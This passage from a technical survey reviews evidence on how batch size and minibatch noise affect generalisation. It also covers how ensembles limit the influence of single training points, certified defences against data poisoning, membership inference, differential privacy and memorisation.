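| CIFAR-100, deep | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

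The large-batch networks did worse on new data, although they fitted their training data about as well as the small-batch networks, with average training accuracy above 98% in every case. Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima, around which the loss rises steeply, until they settle in a flat one.

The experiments show that sharpness and test accuracy were correlated, but not that one caused the other. Sharpness also depends on which weights a network uses to represent a function. The two linear units from the dropout example make identical predictions, although one has weights of 2 and 3 and the other has weights of 6 and 1. If both fit a single example with input 1 perfectly, and the loss is half the squared error, the largest curvature is 2² + 3² = 13 for the first unit and 6² + 1² = 37 for the second, which makes the second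 almost three times as sharp.

A simpler explanation for the gap is that large batches allow too few updates. With 50,000 images, one pass has about 195 updates at a batch size of 256, but only ten if each batch holds 10% of the data. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) made this argument. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the number of updates closed the gap completely. The survey also describes training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, by increasing the step size in proportion to the batch size. In many other applications, though, large batches still did worse after extensive tuning.

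### Full-batch training that matches minibatches

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in every update. They started with settings suited to minibatches and adjusted them until a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, performed as well as it did with batches of 128.

| Training | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
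|---|---|---|
| Minibatches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many passes, new step sizes | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, step size doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Same, with the penalty on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Clipping shortens an update whenever the gradient is longer than a set limit. It adds no noise and leaves the loss function unchanged, but it keeps training stable at large step sizes. With clipping, the training loss was similar to that of minibatch training. Longer training and clipping together closed 18.4 points of the original 20.3-point gap, so most of the gap came from poor optimisation.

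Gaining the last two points required regularisation. The penalty was the average squared gradient length over fixed blocks of 128 or 32 images, which Smith and colleagues had derived as the hidden penalty of minibatch training. Adding it to ordinary minibatch training raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, as one would expect if minibatches already supply it. The experiment is evidence that training does not need randomness, but also that minibatches help by penalising disagreement between gradients.

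Adding simple noise to the original full-batch run did not close the gap. One kind of noise raised accuracy from 75.42% to 79.25%, and another lowered it to 61.41%. This is weak evidence about noise in general, because the original run had only 300 updates and was badly undertrained.

To remove the remaining randomness from flipping and cropping the training images, Geiping and colleagues fixed ten altered copies of each image in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for minibatch training. Without altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while minibatch training reached 84.32% at the default step size and 90.07% at double that size. The full-batch method also worked for several other image networks. It takes far too much computation for normal use, since it needs ten times as many passes and extra gradient calculations for the penalty.

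### A 2.25-point gap in 2026

In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with seven batch sizes. The network reached 100% training accuracy at every batch size, but test accuracy was 2.25 percentage points higher with batches of 32 than with batches of 2,048. Johannsen calls this direct evidence that minibatch noise influences which solution training finds.

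The gap is larger than the variation between runs. Each figure is an average over five seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.4 points. The comparison controls much less well for training length and step size. All the networks trained for 80 passes, so those with batches of 32 had about 64 times as many updates as those with batches of 2,048. The paper describes step sizes that grow in proportion to batch size, but the listed step sizes do so only in the middle of the range. The third column below shows the ratio of step size to batch size, relative to its value at batch size 128.

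| Batch size | Step size | Relative ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.005 | 2.0 | 85.52% |
| 64 | 0.0075 | 1.5 | 85.47% |
| 128 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 84.72% |
| 256 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 84.74% |
| 512 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 84.28% |
| 1,024 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 84.17% |
| 2,048 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 83.27% |

Accuracy falls by only 0.55 points between batch sizes of 128 and 1,024, where the ratio is constant. That is a quarter of the gap, and the rest arises where the ratio changes. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that test accuracy depends mainly on this ratio, so the noise may well matter here. But nobody tuned the step size for each batch size, and doing so might have removed much of the gap. Adam with batches of 128 reached 85.47%, almost the same as the best small-batch result.

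Johannsen also reports that full-batch training reached only 32.71% and takes this as a sign that randomness is critical. That run used 5,000 images, a step size of 0.001 and 80 passes, which gave only 80 updates. It fitted only 36.7% of its training images, so it doesn't show how well a fully trained full-batch network would do. Another table in the paper gives a test accuracy of 65.8% for a network of the same size, also with 100% training accuracy. The paper doesn't explain the difference of almost 20 points, which is another reason not to put much weight on a gap of 2.25 points.

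### Training that sees each example once

Large language models have mostly been trained with about one pass through their data. When training instead repeats a fixed data set, the minibatch gradients average to the gradient of the training loss, which includes the effect of accidental patterns in those examples. Noise can help by keeping the weights away from solutions that depend on these patterns. In a single pass, every batch is a fresh sample, so its gradient is on average the gradient of the loss on new data. There is no fixed training set to overfit, and the noise only makes each update a less accurate step towards lowering that loss.

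This argument is not quite a proof, because a network's loss has many minima and noise could still steer training towards better ones. Regularisation can also help in a single pass. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, found that a little weight decay lowered the test loss of an image classifier that saw each image once.

They tested the effect of noise by comparing batch sizes on fresh and repeated data, using a ResNet-18 on five million synthetic images, a ConvNext on ImageNet and GPT-2-small on web text. For ImageNet, "fresh" meant ten passes with random alterations. On repeated data, large batches were ahead at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss. On fresh data, large batches stayed ahead throughout.

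This comparison gave every run the same number of updates, so a run with batches of 512 saw eight times as much data as one with batches of 64. That is a reasonable test of whether noise itself helps, but it favours large batches. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the image results against the number of examples instead, runs with larger batches did worse on fresh data too, because they had made fewer updates.

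A second experiment avoids this problem by training GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) with batches of 64, then switching to 512 partway through. After the switch, the loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a model trained with batches of 512 from the start, shifted in time. If the early noise had led the model to a different kind of solution, its predictions should have stayed different. But at equal loss, they differed from those of a large-batch model only about as much as the predictions of two large-batch models with different seeds differed from each other. The image classifier behaved similarly. This is good evidence that noise has no lasting effect in a single pass, at least for models of this size.

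### Why small batches can still win

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*. They trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences and tuning four optimisers at each batch size. All four did best with the smallest batches.

The two studies are compatible because they hold different things constant. Marek and colleagues gave every run the same amount of text, so a batch size of 1 allowed 4,096 times as many updates as a batch size of 4,096. They explain their result in terms of optimisation, since a large batch has to make up for its few updates with large steps, and a gradient predicts the loss poorly far from the current weights. This matters less for small steps, so small batches also worked well over a much wider range of settings.

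Marek and colleagues trace the poor results of very small batches in earlier experiments to Adam's β₂ setting. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients typically are, and β₂ is the share of the old estimate kept at each update. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's influence halves after 13.5 updates. That half-life spans about 6,900 sequences at a batch size of 512 but only 13.5 at a batch size of 1, which makes the estimate erratic. Keeping the half-life at 6,900 sequences with a batch size of 1 requires β₂ = 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999. When they repeated one of the earlier experiments with β₂ corrected in this way, batches of 16 and 32 did as well as batches of 128 and 256.

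In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Adam with single-sequence batches beat a standard configuration with batches of 512, but the standard configuration had not been tuned. In a model with 124 million parameters, the two performed equally well when the step size was tuned for both. So small batches can match large ones for the same amount of computation, and they are easier to tune, but neither finding requires the noise to act as a regulariser.

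### Minibatch noise in Adam

Smith and colleagues derived their hidden penalty for plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) derived an approximate equivalent for Adam. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, with memory set by β₁, and divides it by an estimate of gradient size controlled by β₂. Because the past gradients were computed at earlier weights, Cattaneo and Shigida rewrote the update as if every gradient came from the current weights and added a correction for the difference. This correction acts like an extra term in the loss.

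Averaged over batch orders and simplified, the correction penalises the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which serves as a rough measure of sharpness. The strength of the penalty is proportional to

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂) + K · S/b.

Here K depends on β₁ and β₂, and b is the batch size. The noise scale S is Γ (the earlier measure of disagreement between examples) divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With the common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first two terms give 9 − 999 = −990, so without noise, Adam's memory pushes training towards sharper regions. Lowering β₂ to 0.95 changes the sum to −10, which weakens this push, and setting β₁ = β₂ removes it.

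Noise adds the third term, which has the opposite effect for these settings. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, the formula implies that a larger β₂ is better for flatness when the batch is much smaller than 2S, and a smaller β₂ is better when the batch is much larger than 2S.

The noise scale also changes during training. In the rent example with size as the only feature, S is 0.24 when the coefficient is zero. At a coefficient of 2, close to the least-squares value, the gradients nearly cancel and S is 17. A batch that is large relative to the noise scale early in training can therefore be small relative to it later.

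Cattaneo and Shigida trained a small Transformer on WikiText-2 until it overfitted. A larger β₂ mostly improved the best result on held-out text with small batches but worsened it with large ones. They found the same reversal in a 280-million-parameter model trained once on each text. The theory drops several terms and replaces the weights' separate noise levels with their average, so it predicts only the direction of the effect.

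Marek and colleagues also recommend a larger β₂ for small batches, but for reasons of optimisation, so we can't tell why it helps just from the fact that it does. In the single-pass run, where overfitting is not a concern, their explanation for the lower loss seems at least as likely. Cattaneo and Shigida argue that flatness could still matter there, because sharp models may lose more accuracy when developers later compress or retrain them.

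### What happens when the data repeat

High-quality text is limited, so developers may increasingly have to reuse it. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained language models repeatedly on the same billion tokens, tuning the step size, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. This avoids the main weaknesses of Johannsen's CIFAR-10 comparison.

For all three model sizes, loss on held-out text was lowest with batches of about 64 sequences, well below the 512 to 2,048 common for models of this scale. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.977 at a batch size of 64 and 3.124 at 512. Results from three separate samples of a billion tokens differed by less than 0.01. The smaller batches also made repeating the data more useful, and the best result came after 20 passes instead of 8.

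Late in training, the model trained with batches of 512 had a lower training loss than the one trained with batches of 64, but a higher loss on new text, so too few updates cannot explain this gap. The model with larger batches had overfitted more, as one would expect if small batches regularise. Min considers gradient noise the likely reason.

Noise alone cannot explain these results, however. Batches of 16 are noisier than batches of 64, yet they overfitted more, ending with a lower training loss and a higher loss on new text. Min attributes this to the extra updates. Adam's settings may also have contributed, because β₂ was 0.95 at every batch size. If that value suits batches of 512, the rule proposed by Marek and colleagues gives 0.994 for batches of 64 and 0.998 for batches of 16. Tuning β₂ as well could change which batch size works best.

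Min also varied how the text was arranged in each pass. The table shows the loss on held-out text for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Arrangement | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batches in every pass | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Sequences reshuffled into new batches | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
| Documents recombined into new sequences | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| Recombined, with extra weight decay and shared embeddings | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

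The advantage of small batches was largest when nothing was reshuffled, so it does not depend on fresh random draws. Gradients still differ between fixed batches, so the gradient-disagreement penalty could still have an effect. Geiping and colleagues found a similar result with images. Fixing the minibatches lowered accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.25%, and they attribute most of that loss to a side effect on the network's normalisation layers.

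The gap also narrowed as other forms of regularisation were added, and the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128. More unique text raised the best batch size too, by about half for each tripling according to a rough fit. Both patterns suggest that small batches act as a regulariser, and that they matter less when there is other regularisation or less overfitting to prevent. Kim and colleagues had kept the batch size fixed when they found that repeated data called for unusually strong weight decay.

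The most direct test of whether noise explains the advantage of small batches would be to add suitable noise to large ones and see whether the advantage disappears. Min tried this, but the gradients repeatedly spiked and training became unstable. Reducing the batch size during training did not help either. The evidence that noise is responsible therefore remains indirect.

Training with small batches may also take too long to be practical. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on ten trillion unique tokens, would need more than 20 years to get close to its best loss. The experiments stopped at 1.5 billion parameters and three billion tokens, so this figure is only illustrative, but it suggests that developers of the largest models will often choose larger batches and seek regularisation from other sources.

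### Test error, flatness and deleted examples

All the batch-size experiments in this section measured accuracy or loss on held-out data. Keskar and colleagues, Johannsen, and Cattaneo and Shigida also measured sharpness. Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss around the final weights and found it flatter after training with clipping and the gradient penalty. Vyas and colleagues compared the predictions of different runs. None of these experiments removed a training example and retrained, so none measured instance instability.

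Flatness cannot replace that measurement. Near a single best fit, the estimate from the bootstrap account implies that removing an example with a given gradient moves the weights more when the loss is flatter. Small batches could still reduce the effect of an example if they also make its gradient smaller, but a sharpness score does not show whether they do.

Hardt and colleagues have come closest to testing whether minibatch noise makes a network less sensitive to its training data. They compared networks whose training data differed in one example. A direct test would repeat this comparison at several batch sizes, with the step size tuned for each and enough seeds to average out chance.

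## Whether rare and unusual training points are protected too

The stability theorem for subbagging limits the average effect of deleting a training point. Even when the average is low, a single point can have a large effect. That point is likely to be unusual, because few others are similar enough to replace it. A limit on the average also gives little protection against someone who tampers with the data or tries to find out whose records a model used, because that person can target the points with large effects.

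### The largest possible effect of one point

In a large subbagged ensemble with outputs between −M and M, only a share p of the members train on any given point. Deleting that point changes their average output by at most 2M and leaves the other members unchanged, so the ensemble's prediction moves by at most 2pM. With n = 1,000 training points and p = 0.1, this limit is 0.2M. The average-case theorem limits the typical change to about 0.011M, 19 times smaller. The same reasoning gives a limit of 2qM for deleting a feature when each member uses a share q of the features.

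The average-case theorem limits how many points can have such a large effect on one prediction. In this example, the squared changes over all 1,000 points can sum to at most about 0.11M². A change of 0.2M contributes 0.04M², so at most two points can have the maximum effect on the same prediction.

But different predictions can depend on different points. The memorising learner of Soloff and colleagues predicts 1 at the location of each point in its sample and 0 everywhere else. After subbagging, the prediction at each training point's location is p, and it drops to 0 if that point is removed. Every training point therefore has the largest possible effect on one prediction, even though each prediction depends on at most one point. The example also proves that, when outputs lie between 0 and 1, no worst-case guarantee for all learners can limit the effect of removing a point to less than p.

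### Votes that survive tampering

If an ensemble classifies by majority vote, a small enough change in the votes does not change the prediction. Suppose each member trains on a random 1% of the points, and an attacker changes ten points. A member avoids all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the attack affects about 9.6% of the members. At worst, all of these members had voted for the winning class and now vote for the runner-up. Each switch narrows the lead by two votes, so if the lead was above about 19 percentage points, the prediction stays the same whatever the attacker does to the ten points.

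If the attacker can only delete points, a lead of just over 9.6 percentage points is enough, because the members that saw the deleted points drop out of the ensemble but don't change their votes.

In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved this rule for bagging and showed that no better rule holds for every learner. They trained 1,000 networks on MNIST, each on 100 random draws from the 60,000 training digits. If an attacker alters 100 digits, the changes reach about 15% of such networks, so a prediction needs a lead of about 31 points for the guarantee to apply. The ensemble classified 91.1% of the test digits correctly with a large enough lead. Because 1,000 networks give only an estimate of the vote shares, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. Larger samples made the ensemble more accurate on clean data, but its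 guaranteed accuracy fell faster as the number of altered digits grew.

MNIST is an easy task, and small training sets reduce accuracy much more on harder ones. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes. They split the 1.28 million training images into separate groups and trained one network on each, so each image could affect only one vote. The last column below follows from their theorem and gives the largest number of inserted or removed images for which the prediction can be guaranteed not to change, even if the vote is unanimous.

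| Groups | Test accuracy | Largest possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 0 images |
| 3 | 35.92% | 1 image |
| 4 | 32.06% | 2 images |
| 7 | 25.96% | 3 images |
| 9 | 23.57% | 4 images |
| 16 | 18.29% | 8 images |

Protection against eight images is too little to justify losing 34 percentage points of accuracy. The networks in the ensembles were also narrower than the single network, but this explains little of the loss, since a single network as narrow as those in the four-group ensemble reached 50.72% when it trained on all the images. The main problem is that each network has too little data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) also objects that voting ensembles may need thousands of times more data than a single classifier.

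In practice, voting can protect against more tampering than the theorem guarantees. Wang and Feizi added a black square to 32 training images and gave them all the same false label, so that a network might learn to assign this label to any image with the square. The attack succeeded on 70% of test images with the single network and on 23% with the 16-group ensemble. Each network in the ensemble had seen only about two of the altered images, which was often too few to learn the pattern. The ensemble helped much less with 128 altered images, when the success rates were 95% and 84%.

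The guarantee is cautious because it assumes that one altered point can always change a member's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) used an idealisation of very wide networks to calculate how many labels an attacker would actually have to change. On CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified image withstood 219 changed labels with 10 groups but only 173 with 1,000. This experiment used a strong ridge penalty, and with weak penalties more groups helped. In another test, on telling 1s from 7s, a single model kept a guaranteed accuracy of nearly 80% at a level of tampering where the best ensemble's was zero. These results cover only changes to labels, but they suggest that splitting the data can weaken a learner that is already robust. Subbagging similarly weakened the average stability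 of stable classifiers.

An ensemble doesn't need random samples for this kind of protection. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) made bagging more robust by replacing the random draws with a fixed rule that limits how many ensemble members each training point can influence.

### Why a small effect can still reveal a training point

Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training set. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, a successful attack could reveal that someone had been a patient there. A training point can have very little influence and still be easy to detect. In the memorising ensemble with p = 0.01, the prediction is 0.01 at every training point and 0 everywhere else, so anyone who sees the exact predictions can identify the whole training set.

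Even a ridge penalty can make detection easier. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Parameters or Privacy* for linear regression with independent normal features and many more features than points. Their attacker sees a point's features and the model's prediction for it, but not its true response. The model has partly fitted the noise in its training data, so its predictions vary more for training points than for new ones. A prediction far from zero therefore suggests the point was in the training set.

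The table applies this reasoning to a case with ten features per point (γ = 10) and noise as strong as the signal (σ² = 1). The attacker's advantage is the share of training points correctly identified minus the share of new points wrongly identified as training points. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

| | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of predictions for training points | 2.0 | 0.51 |
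| Variance of predictions for new points | 0.21 | 0.049 |
| Ratio of the two variances | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Attacker's advantage | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The penalty cuts the average leverage of a training point from 1 to 0.49, so each label has about half as much influence on its own prediction. Membership in the training set still becomes slightly easier to infer, because the penalty lowers the variance for new points proportionally more than for training points.

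Minipatch ensembles might share this weakness, since Yao and colleagues found that they perform nearly the same as ridge regression. But Yao and colleagues did not test privacy, and most of their experiments had far more points than features, a setting where the theorem does not apply. Tan and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which dropout, ensembling and weight decay also either failed to reduce the attacker's advantage or increased it.

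But regularisation does not always harm privacy. Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022) found in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* that adding parameters to a classifier can improve both accuracy and privacy if the regularisation is chosen properly. Their theory covers logistic regression with a ridge penalty, and their experiments used neural networks with early stopping. Their finding is compatible with the earlier theorem because that theorem varies the penalty while keeping the number of parameters fixed.

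### What random sampling adds to noise

Differential privacy gives a worst-case guarantee against membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models* (2020) states the standard definition. A randomised method A satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With a smaller ε, the record has less effect on the probabilities, and δ is an allowance for rare failures. If δ = 0 and the record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data, no attacker can guess which correctly more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. This is 73% for ε = 1 and 52.5% for ε = 0.1.

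The usual way to get such a guarantee is to add noise. When training neural networks, differentially private gradient descent limits the length of each example's gradient and adds normally distributed noise to every minibatch update.

Random sampling makes this noise more effective, which researchers call privacy amplification by subsampling. Suppose a noisy method satisfies the definition with δ = 0, and we run it on a secret sample that includes each record with probability p. With probability 1 − p, a given record is not in the sample and makes no difference. Otherwise, it can raise the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε. Overall, the factor is at most

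1 − p + pe^ε.

With ε = 1 and p = 0.01, this lowers the factor from 2.72 to 1.017, which corresponds to an ε of 0.017. But the privacy loss builds up over updates. Simply adding it up over 1,000 updates gives an ε of 17, although more careful accounting gives a lower total.

Sampling alone gives much weaker protection. Without added noise, a method can produce an output that is possible only if a particular record was sampled. No finite ε covers this case, so δ has to be at least p, the probability of sampling that record. For example, an agency might publish a random 1% of its records in full. Each person has a 99% chance of being left out, but the people in the sample have no protection. Publishing an ensemble makes this worse. If each of 100 members uses a random 1% of the records, a given record has a 63% chance of being used by at least one of them.

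Ordinary minibatch training has no such guarantee either. It adds no noise beyond the choice of examples, and over a full pass it uses every example. The formula above also assumes fresh, independent draws at each update, so it does not apply directly to shuffled passes.

### Estimating the effect of one example on a network

For neural networks without added noise, researchers usually have to measure an example's effect by retraining. A common measure is the memorisation score, which *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) defines as the probability that a network classifies an example correctly after training on it, minus the same probability after training without it. A score near 1 means that the network gets the example right only if it was trained on it. *APEX* (2026) notes that high scores tend to occur for atypical or difficult examples.

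Both probabilities depend on random choices made during training, so estimating them separately for each of 50,000 examples would take far too many training runs.

Training many networks on random halves of the data takes less compute. Each example's score is estimated by comparing the networks trained on it with those trained without it, so every network is used to estimate every score. With 100 networks, the standard error of a score can still be as large as 0.1.

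This noise is especially troublesome when researchers search for the most influential examples. Suppose none of 50,000 examples had any effect, and networks classified each one correctly half the time. With 100 networks, the highest estimated score would still be about 0.4 by chance. A list of the most memorised examples may therefore contain many flukes unless it is based on a large number of networks.

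The method also measures a slightly different effect from that of deleting one example from the full data set. Networks trained on half the data have fewer similar examples to learn from, so a single example may matter more to them. For example, if two photographs are almost identical, deleting one from the full data set changes little because the other remains, but a random half often lacks both.

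*Anatomy of a failure* saves computation by measuring the effect of removal only for the hardest 5% of training examples. This is reasonable if difficult examples are the ones that networks memorise, but it cannot detect influential examples outside that group.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, also trained many image classifiers, with each example included at random half the time. They tracked how easily an attacker could tell, as training progressed, whether an example had been included. Examples that were hard to learn were the most exposed, and their exposure was largely settled early in training. This is good evidence that unusual examples need more protection than typical ones, although the study did not compare dropout rates or batch sizes.

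### Dropout and the exposure of training examples

*ML-Leaks* (2018) proposed dropout as a defence against membership inference, on the grounds that reducing overfitting gives an attacker less to detect. *Stolen Memories* (2019) found that dropout was only a modest defence, and its attack succeeded even against networks with a negligible generalisation gap.

*On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş, 2020) compared eight kinds of regularisation on three image data sets. Without any of them, the attacker's advantage on CIFAR-10 was 36%. Dropout reduced the advantage by about 40%, and random cropping of the training images reduced it by 87%. Settings chosen for the best accuracy reduced it much less, by an average across the eight methods of 22% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with more classes.

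Kaya and colleagues also measured how much they had to alter an image before the network classified it with high confidence. Training and test images still differed on this measure even when the known attacks failed completely. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of privacy, because a better attack might use the remaining difference.

*The Influence of Dropout on Membership Inference in Differentially Private Models* (2021), a smaller study, found that dropout made attacks more accurate. Attacks on a small CIFAR-10 network were right 60.2% of the time with dropout and 54.8% without it. Adding differentially private training to dropout lowered attack accuracy only to 60.0%. This does not contradict the theory, since even with δ = 0, any ε above about 0.41 allows an attacker to be right that often. The conflict with Kaya and colleagues is harder to explain, but the two studies used different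 networks, and whether dropout helps or harms privacy may depend on the network.

More recent work measures memorisation with deliberately wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorising them. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained image classifiers on ImageNet with 10% of the labels wrong, varying dropout, label smoothing and weight decay. It reports that regularisers can effectively reduce memorisation, and that weight decay lowered accuracy on the wrong labels almost to zero.

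Suppressing unusual examples is useful when they are wrong, but it can be harmful when they are right, because a model that is insensitive to its only example of something cannot learn much from it. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), networks learned to add the numbers represented by three images. Ten of the training images were unfamiliar handwritten characters that each appeared only once. Strong weight decay stopped the networks from memorising these characters. This raised the training loss only slightly, but the networks did much worse on new sums that included the characters.

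### Batch size and memorisation

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) tested batch size directly in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. They trained language models with one billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, including book passages that appeared between 1 and 128 times. They gave each model the start of a passage and measured how closely its continuation matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1 where unrelated texts score about 0.18. Models trained with batches of 0.5 million tokens reproduced less of the passages than those trained with batches of 2 million, and the gap in scores reached 0.15 for the most repeated passages.

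This result does not show that minibatch noise prevents memorisation. All the models saw the same amount of text, so smaller batches also meant more updates, and the models trained with them did better on most other tests too. The difference was largest for passages repeated more than 32 times, so it is weak evidence about rare text.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that random draws hinder memorisation. Small models trained to store sets of facts needed fewer dimensions when every update used the whole data set in a fixed order. Random draws caused problems even when each sample was several times larger than the data set, so small batches alone cannot explain the effect. The paper's explanation is that occasional unlucky batches produced large updates in the wrong direction, which slowed learning. This suggests that sampling made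 all the facts harder to store, rather than specially protecting unusual ones.

Batch normalisation further complicates comparisons of batch size in many image networks. It rescales values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current minibatch, so changing the batch size changes both the gradient noise and the normalisation. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) reports that batch normalisation increases memorisation at a range of batch sizes.

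Tests that check whether a model reproduces its training text can also miss rare examples. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) notes that language models seldom memorise text that is rarely repeated. But membership inference can detect that a text was in the training data even when the model can't reproduce it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found cases where membership inference scored 0.97 although none of the training text could be extracted. It also found that membership became hard to infer for the average example once the data set was large enough relative to the model. This may not hold for extreme cases of memorisation, since *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they often become more pronounced as the average loss falls.

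In image generators, whether an unusual training image appears protected can depend on the test. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) added images to a training set of 10,000 photographs, varying how unusual they were and how many copies it included. Among 100,000 generated images, a near-copy of an added image typically appeared only if the training set had contained about eight copies of it, however unusual it was. A more sensitive measure, based on the model's internal behaviour, detected the most unusual images even when the training set had contained only one copy.

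## Whether selection has to be uniform

The stability theorems for ensembles assume uniform selection, but a practitioner may prefer to train more often on the points a model gets wrong, or on the features that seem to predict the response. With unequal probabilities, the guarantees still hold in a weaker form. Probabilities that depend on the training data are a harder problem, because deleting one point can then change which points or features are selected for every member of the ensemble.

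### What the stability proof needs

Soloff and colleagues assume that the sampling is symmetric across points, so a sample of points 1 and 2 is as likely as one of points 3 and 4. They also fix the sampling distribution without looking at the data. After deleting a point, they draw from the same distribution, restricted to samples without that point.

The proof can do without equal treatment if points enter a sample independently. Suppose point i enters with its own fixed probability pᵢ. The covariance argument then gives

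Σᵢ (f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x))² · (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ ≤ M².

The instance instability is therefore at most M²/n times the largest value of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). The same bound holds for features, with d replacing n and qⱼ replacing pᵢ. If the largest qⱼ is 0.8, the largest value of qⱼ/(1 − qⱼ) is 4, compared with 0.14 when every feature has a probability of 0.12. This makes the guarantee about 29 times weaker, but it still improves as the number of features grows.

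An earlier step of the proof treats the retrained ensemble as the average of the original members that lack the deleted point. That step fails if the selection probabilities depend on the data, because deleting the point can change the probabilities, and the retrained ensemble would then average a different mix of members. This adds a change of up to 2M times the share of members whose draws have to change, including members that never trained on the deleted point.

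In the rent example, suppose the agent averages very many least-squares fits, each using all six flats but only one feature. The agent draws each feature with a probability proportional to the squared error it removes by itself. The probabilities are 93% for size, 7% for floor, and less than 1% each for age and distance. Deleting flat C lowers floor's probability to zero and raises distance's to 16%. For a flat of size 1 that is otherwise typical, deleting C moves the prediction by 0.15 if the probabilities stay fixed, and by 0.33 if the agent recomputes them. The change in probabilities can also offset the change in the fits. If the new flat's distance is also one unit above typical, recomputing the probabilities reduces the change in the prediction from 0.15 to 0.07.

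The clipping rule of Soloff and colleagues also depends on the data, but it adds little instability because few deletions change the range of the responses. The same argument does not apply to adaptive draws, because they depend on errors and feature scores, which change slightly with almost every deletion.

A method can keep a guarantee by drawing candidates uniformly and using the labels only to choose among them, as a random forest does. In the analysis by Ma and Sun, if a feature is deleted, retraining with the same seed produces the same candidates except for that feature. The deletion can still affect later choices, so their bounds weaken as the number of steps grows.

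Another way is to draw rows uniformly, run the entire adaptive method separately on each sample, and average the results. The theorem of Soloff and colleagues applies to any learner with bounded predictions, including an adaptive one. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train many adaptive ensembles instead of one.

### Unequal probabilities for dropout

Unequal selection does not have to depend on the responses. With one keep probability for all inputs, dropout differs from ridge because its penalty on a feature grows with the feature's sum of squares, which is about n times its variance. LeJeune and colleagues show that dropout can match ridge if each feature has its own keep probability, given by

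(1 − qⱼ)/qⱼ = λ/(n · variance of feature j).

If λ/n = 1, the right side is 1/4 for a feature with variance 4, so its keep probability should be 0.8. For a feature with variance 0.25, the right side is 4 and the keep probability should be 0.2. If both features were kept with probability 0.5, dropout would penalise the first 16 times as heavily as the second.

If training doesn't rescale the kept values, each coefficient also has to be multiplied by its own qⱼ afterwards. Otherwise, the two coefficients would be 1.25 and 5 times their ridge values, and no single factor could correct both.

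The rule works for correlated features too. In the rent table, the sum of squares is 12 for size and 4 for each of the other features. Keeping size with probability 1/2 and the others with probability 1/4 gives exactly the ridge coefficients for λ = 12.

Even this rule can make the draws depend on the data, if the agent estimates the variances from the training table. In the model with size alone, deleting flat F lowers the sum of squares from 12 to 8. If q stays at 1/2, the prediction for a flat of size 1 changes by 0.04. Recomputing q lowers it to 0.4, and the prediction then changes by 0.18, as it does under ridge. Matching ridge more closely therefore makes the model more sensitive to losing this flat.

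### When few features matter

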